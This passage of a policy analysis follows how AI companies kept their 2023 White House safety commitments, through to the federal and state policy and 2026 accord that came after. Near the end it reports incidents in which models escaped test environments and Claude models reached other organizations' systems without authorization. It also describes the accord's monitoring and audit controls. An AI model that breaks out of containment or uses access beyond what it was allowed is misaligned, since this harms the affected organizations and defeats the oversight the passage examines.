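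A more critical anniversary article, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, relied heavily on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies' safety work for a project called AI Lab Watch. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly, but he alleged some outright failures.

The clearest allegation concerned self-replication, one of five subjects that companies had promised to give "significant attention" in red-teaming. Stein-Perlman said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta told Transformer that it did not test for self-replication specifically but did assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor. That leaves open whether testing for a precursor is enough. The scope clause may also have exempted some of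 Meta's models.

The evidence on OpenAI's bug bounty is contradictory. Stein-Perlman said that the programme excluded problems with OpenAI's models, even though the commitments covered such problems. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for bounties because it had expanded the programme to include model issues. A later change of policy does not obviously explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues cite an OpenAI document from 2023, before Stein-Perlman made his allegation. They may have disagreed with him about which problems count as "model issues". Stein-Perlman also pointed out that the commitments were worded loosely enough that a bounty could comply while leaving out many model problems. The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

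A review of company documents can miss problems like those reported in OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o. Transformer repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal safety tests into a single week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had promised to red-team its models but not to spend any particular length of time on it, so a rushed test might still have met the commitment. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, but they excluded press reports and assessed a later model, o1, so their score could not have reflected the complaint.

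Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told Transformer that companies had put together "the trappings" of responsible development "without a lot of the follow-through". He added that outsiders did not know the results of the companies' red-teaming, or exactly what they were testing for.

### Anthropic's deleted page

*Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (People of Color in Tech, March 2025) reported, citing the watchdog group The Midas Project, that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 commitments from its site. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded that the company still intended to honour them.

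The commitments did not require a company to keep them on its website, so the deletion was not in itself a breach. There is also some evidence that the practices continued. In August 2025 Anthropic described public reports on its models, private bug bounty programmes, and independent testing by British and American government institutes. In July 2026 it reported much the same, and linked this work to later international commitments from the G7 and the Seoul summit. These are the company's own statements, and they do not address the eight White House promises one by one.

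The deletion did make it harder to hold Anthropic to those promises. Later in 2025, using evidence that stopped at the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues praised the company for a page that matched its voluntary commitments to its actions. They suggested that other developers could do the same.

### What the companies said when asked

In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories to report their progress. It was studying both the White House commitments and an accord on AI and elections that 27 companies signed in Munich in February 2024. The resulting review, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), rates only the Munich accord, so its findings offer a comparison but don't show whether companies kept their July 2023 promises.

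The Munich signatories showed a similar pattern. When a US senator wrote to them, 85% gave him some information, but only twelve answered the Brennan Center. Across three opportunities to report, the companies that responded addressed an average of 66.4% of the accord's commitments. The Brennan Center's reviewers trusted the companies more than Wang and colleagues did. Its report, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains that they assumed good faith and did not check the companies' claims against outside information. Even the top rating means only that a company said it had met a commitment and described specific actions.

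The institute also published the emails it received, some of which concern the White House commitments. Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon with a general account of its safety work, although the institute had asked for an answer to each numbered promise. She wrote that Amazon had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods that drew on their expertise in areas such as chemical and biological risks. Wang and colleagues had given Amazon a zero for external red-teaming and recorded no relevant evidence. But they noted under a different indicator that Amazon had reported using external red-teaming but had not published the results. The zero was probably a mistake, or at least a sign of thin disclosure, so it is poor evidence that Amazon broke its promise.

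In its reply, published with Schrantz's, Google went through the White House commitments one by one. Under the promise to share information about dangerous capabilities, it listed its support for a public research-computing project, its signing of the Seoul commitments, and its work on industry guidance and safety benchmarks. It gave no example of telling a government or a competitor about a dangerous capability.

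### Did the promises change anything?

To find out whether the commitments changed what companies did, a researcher would need to compare the signatories' conduct before and after they signed, ideally alongside similar companies that made no promise. Wang and colleagues, who did not set out to do this, searched for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, so practices that predated a promise could count towards keeping it. For example, Cohere and Scale AI each earned their only red-teaming point by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge at DEF CON in August 2023, the month before they signed the commitments.

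There are other reasons to doubt that the commitments had a large effect. Google told the Brennan Center that its commitments built on work dating back to 2014. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories scored well because their business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect what those companies would have done anyway. The launch of the Frontier Model Forum is more plausibly a result of the commitments, because commitment 2 called for such a body. But four companies could hardly have organised it in the five days after the ceremony, so they may have planned it independently or during the negotiations.

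Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future agreements. Each commitment should state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. Commitments should also suit a company's role, so that a business that mostly uses other developers' models does not make the same promises about model weights as one that trains its own. The White House partly did this in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations. Finally, companies should have to account publicly for their actions, for instance in a report six months after signing that also states whether they changed anything because of the promise.

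Such a report would help answer all three questions, but it would still be the company's own account. The Brennan Center proposes that signatories of future accords on AI and elections pay into a common fund for independent audits, and that a board of experts from universities and civil society supervise the auditors.

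## How federal policy has treated company promises since October 2023

The July 2023 commitments began as a White House request. For about fifteen months after October 2023, the federal government also required companies to report on some of the same subjects. Since then it has relied on new requests, and Congress has not passed a general law making the commitments binding.

### Executive Order 14110 and the duty to report

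President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, just over three months after the White House ceremony. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but one part placed a duty on AI companies. For that part, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence.

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* required reports to the government from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Companies had to report how they were training such a model and protecting the training process, who held the model weights and how they were guarded, and how the model had performed in red-teaming.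 Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

Biden took much of the reporting duty in his October 2023 executive order from the July commitments. Until the government issued its own guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report any red-teaming results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Those are four of the five subjects in commitment 1, slightly reworded. The reporting duty left out the fifth, societal harms such as bias, although Biden dealt with discrimination elsewhere in the order.

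In Commitment 6, companies promised to report to the public, leaving out whatever they thought it irresponsible to disclose. Under the order, they reported instead to the government, which had less reason to accept such omissions, but the public learned nothing from these reports.

A requirement to report tests does not oblige a company to run them. Before the guidance existed, a company that had done no red-teaming on self-replication would have had no results to report. A company that got a bad result had only to describe its response. The gap between looking for danger and acting on it, which Ee and O'Brien had found in the July text, therefore remained.

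Anthropic had published its first RSP six weeks before Biden signed the order, so he could have required other developers to write one. The order's legal basis probably explains much of why he didn't. It was a power to collect information, and Biden would most likely have needed a new law to tell companies when they must stop training or hold back a product. RSPs were also very new. Anthropic was the only large developer that had one, and there was no agreement on where the thresholds should lie.

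Ee and O'Brien had also noted that the July text gave no guidance on how companies should decide whether to publish their weights. Biden ordered a study of that question. The resulting report, which the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency released in July 2024, recommended that the government monitor the risks of openly published weights but not restrict their publication for now.

The order's 10^26 threshold no longer reliably identifies frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had used less computing power than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If the order were still in force with its original threshold, Anthropic might not have had to report on those models. The Commerce Department could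 have lowered the threshold, but it would have had to keep doing so as training methods improved. The July 2023 scope clause was vague, but it compared a new model's power with that of existing ones, so it would still have covered a model that advanced the frontier with relatively little computation.

### Testing by agreement

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after the order, had to ask companies for access to their models because it could not demand it. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart then tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them.

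These agreements improved the evidence because federal staff could run their own tests instead of reading a company's account of its tests. They did not give the institute a say over model releases. Biden's October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* made the institute the government's main contact for such testing and told it to try to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, if the companies cooperated.

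President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports, but it had not finished them, so the reporting system ended before it was complete. The July 2023 commitments formally survived because the companies had made them and there was no federal act for Trump to withdraw.

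Trump's officials dropped the reporting duty but kept the voluntary testing. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of regulation "under the guise of national security", but he left the institute's job much the same. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

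The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, continued this approach. It put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers, but did not require developers to take part. It also directed the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. The Biden White House had asked companies to look for both dangerous capabilities and social harms, and the Trump administration kept mainly the focus on dangerous capabilities.

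The government did use its power as a customer. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes an order, issued alongside the AI Action Plan, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and "ideological neutrality" first. Trump could have required red-teaming or a published safety framework in the same way, but the order addressed neutrality instead.

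### Have regulations replaced the promises?

The companies said they intended to keep the July 2023 commitments until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. Executive Order 14110 is the only federal act that came close to meeting that condition. Its reporting duty covered red-teaming results and the security of model weights but did not require companies to offer bounties or label images, and the order is no longer in force. The White House (2026) proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had not enacted by July 2026.

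States have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) lists it with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as recent or pending state laws.

SB 53 changes the legal status of a company's promises more than any federal action has. The company still chooses most of what goes into its framework, but the state can punish it for breaking a commitment it has published there. The company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so a law of this kind would not have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its promise to pause.

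California also adopted the 10^26 threshold. A developer with enough revenue must have a framework if even one of its models exceeds it, but the duty to publish a report with each new model covers only models above the threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases may therefore not need a report, depending on how the state counts the computing power used in later stages of training.

SB 53 overlaps with the July commitments on testing, weight security and public reports. It does not address bounties or research on discrimination, and it does not cover several signatories because they are too small or their models are too modest. On an ordinary reading, the expiry clause has therefore not been met. A large developer in California could argue that state law has replaced some of the developer's eight promises, but the companies wrote the clause to apply to the commitments as a whole.

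### The June 2026 order

By spring 2026, the administration was considering more testing. The New York Times reported that the White House might set up a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before release. In May, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, responded to the report by calling the idea a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate". Hardin (2026) published his statement in *White House working group on AI* and described Mythos, then Anthropic's latest model, as a "wakeup call".

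Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, was milder. According to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, a group led by the National Security Agency was to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. This turns the loose promise to share information in the July 2023 commitments into a request for access to a specific model for a limited period before its release, but leaves the release decision to the company.

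The government then kept the framework confidential. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House in early August to try to clear up confusion about the rules, and that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy. A month later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) thanked Trump for his efforts on AI and asked him to publish the framework.

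Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. The case for hiding the procedure is weaker. Unless the procedure is public, outsiders cannot tell which companies have agreed to take part, what the government does with a worrying result, or whether a company that released a model early has broken its commitment.

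### The 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. The signed text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord followed a series of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organizations' systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

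The accord is very short. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report that goes through the text clause by clause, describes four "layers of controls and audits" that each company must put in place:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into systems.
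- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems are fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that problems are fixed.

| | July 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies, later sixteen | Six companies and President Trump |
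| Main content | Eight promises on testing, security, reporting, labelling and research | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Auditor | None, though outside experts help with red-teaming | One at each company |
| Board oversight | None | An independent committee |
| Public reports | One for each significant new model within scope | None mentioned |
| Deadlines | None | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027, added later |
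| Penalties | None | None |
| Findings that must stop a release | None | None |

Five of the six companies had also signed the 2023 commitments: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The sixth is Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon, two of the original seven, came to the meeting but did not sign. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly wrote the first draft. A source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) said he had begun thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Brandie Nonnecke complained in 2023 that companies wanted to help set their own test, and her complaint fits this account even better.

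The auditor is the most important addition, but its only task under the accord is to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a developer with modest controls that work as designed could pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets a much higher standard, under which auditors use deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The paper found that even the best outside assessments of AI companies fell short of what is normal in more established industries.

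The results also go to the board, with no promise that anyone else will see them. The public may have less evidence about whether Google kept the accord than about commitment 6, which produced public reports.

The accord is a little stronger than the 2023 text on acting on results, because the companies promised to fix the problems they find. They did not promise to fix them before release, or to withhold a model they cannot fix. If an auditor found in December that a model could still break out of its test environment, the company could release it in January and keep working on the problem. The accord is still much weaker on this point than Anthropic's original RSP.

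### The deadlines

The accord included no dates. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for following up on it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it adopted a charter in October. On December 3, the task force and the six companies met and agreed on some dates.

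By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board review is weaker. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

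These are the first promises in this series that an outsider could check against a deadline. An outsider could confirm whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, whereas earlier promises such as "prioritising research" were too vague to check this way. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start before the standards exist, and each company writes its own internal standards.

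Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but a missed deadline carries no penalty. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could go after misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC would probably find it easier to bring a deception case based on the accord than on the 2023 commitments, because a company that said it would hire an auditor and did not would have little room to argue about wording.

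### Self-policing and its critics

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented the accord as an achievement in itself. He wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and argued that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models. Earlier that day, he had promised never to "stifle" the technology. His point about complexity has some merit, since developers understand their models best, but it is an odd argument for an accord whose third layer depends on outside inspection.

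Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic but told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg used almost the same words. The remark is more significant coming from Amodei, because he has asked Congress for binding limits on training and release. Amodei also said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

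Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more welcoming. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he called the document "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Others rejected the approach. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers would reduce the harm. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the computer scientist Robin Jia doubted anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. They added that the companies were already doing some of what they had promised, or had promised it before.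 Critics had made the same point in July 2023.

The signatories did allow for later legislation. "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," they wrote. This is more cautious than the Biden White House, which in 2023 had described its commitments as a first step towards binding obligations. Congress has had proposals to consider. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft Great American AI Act. But on the day of the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's own AI task force, and he called consensus "elusive".
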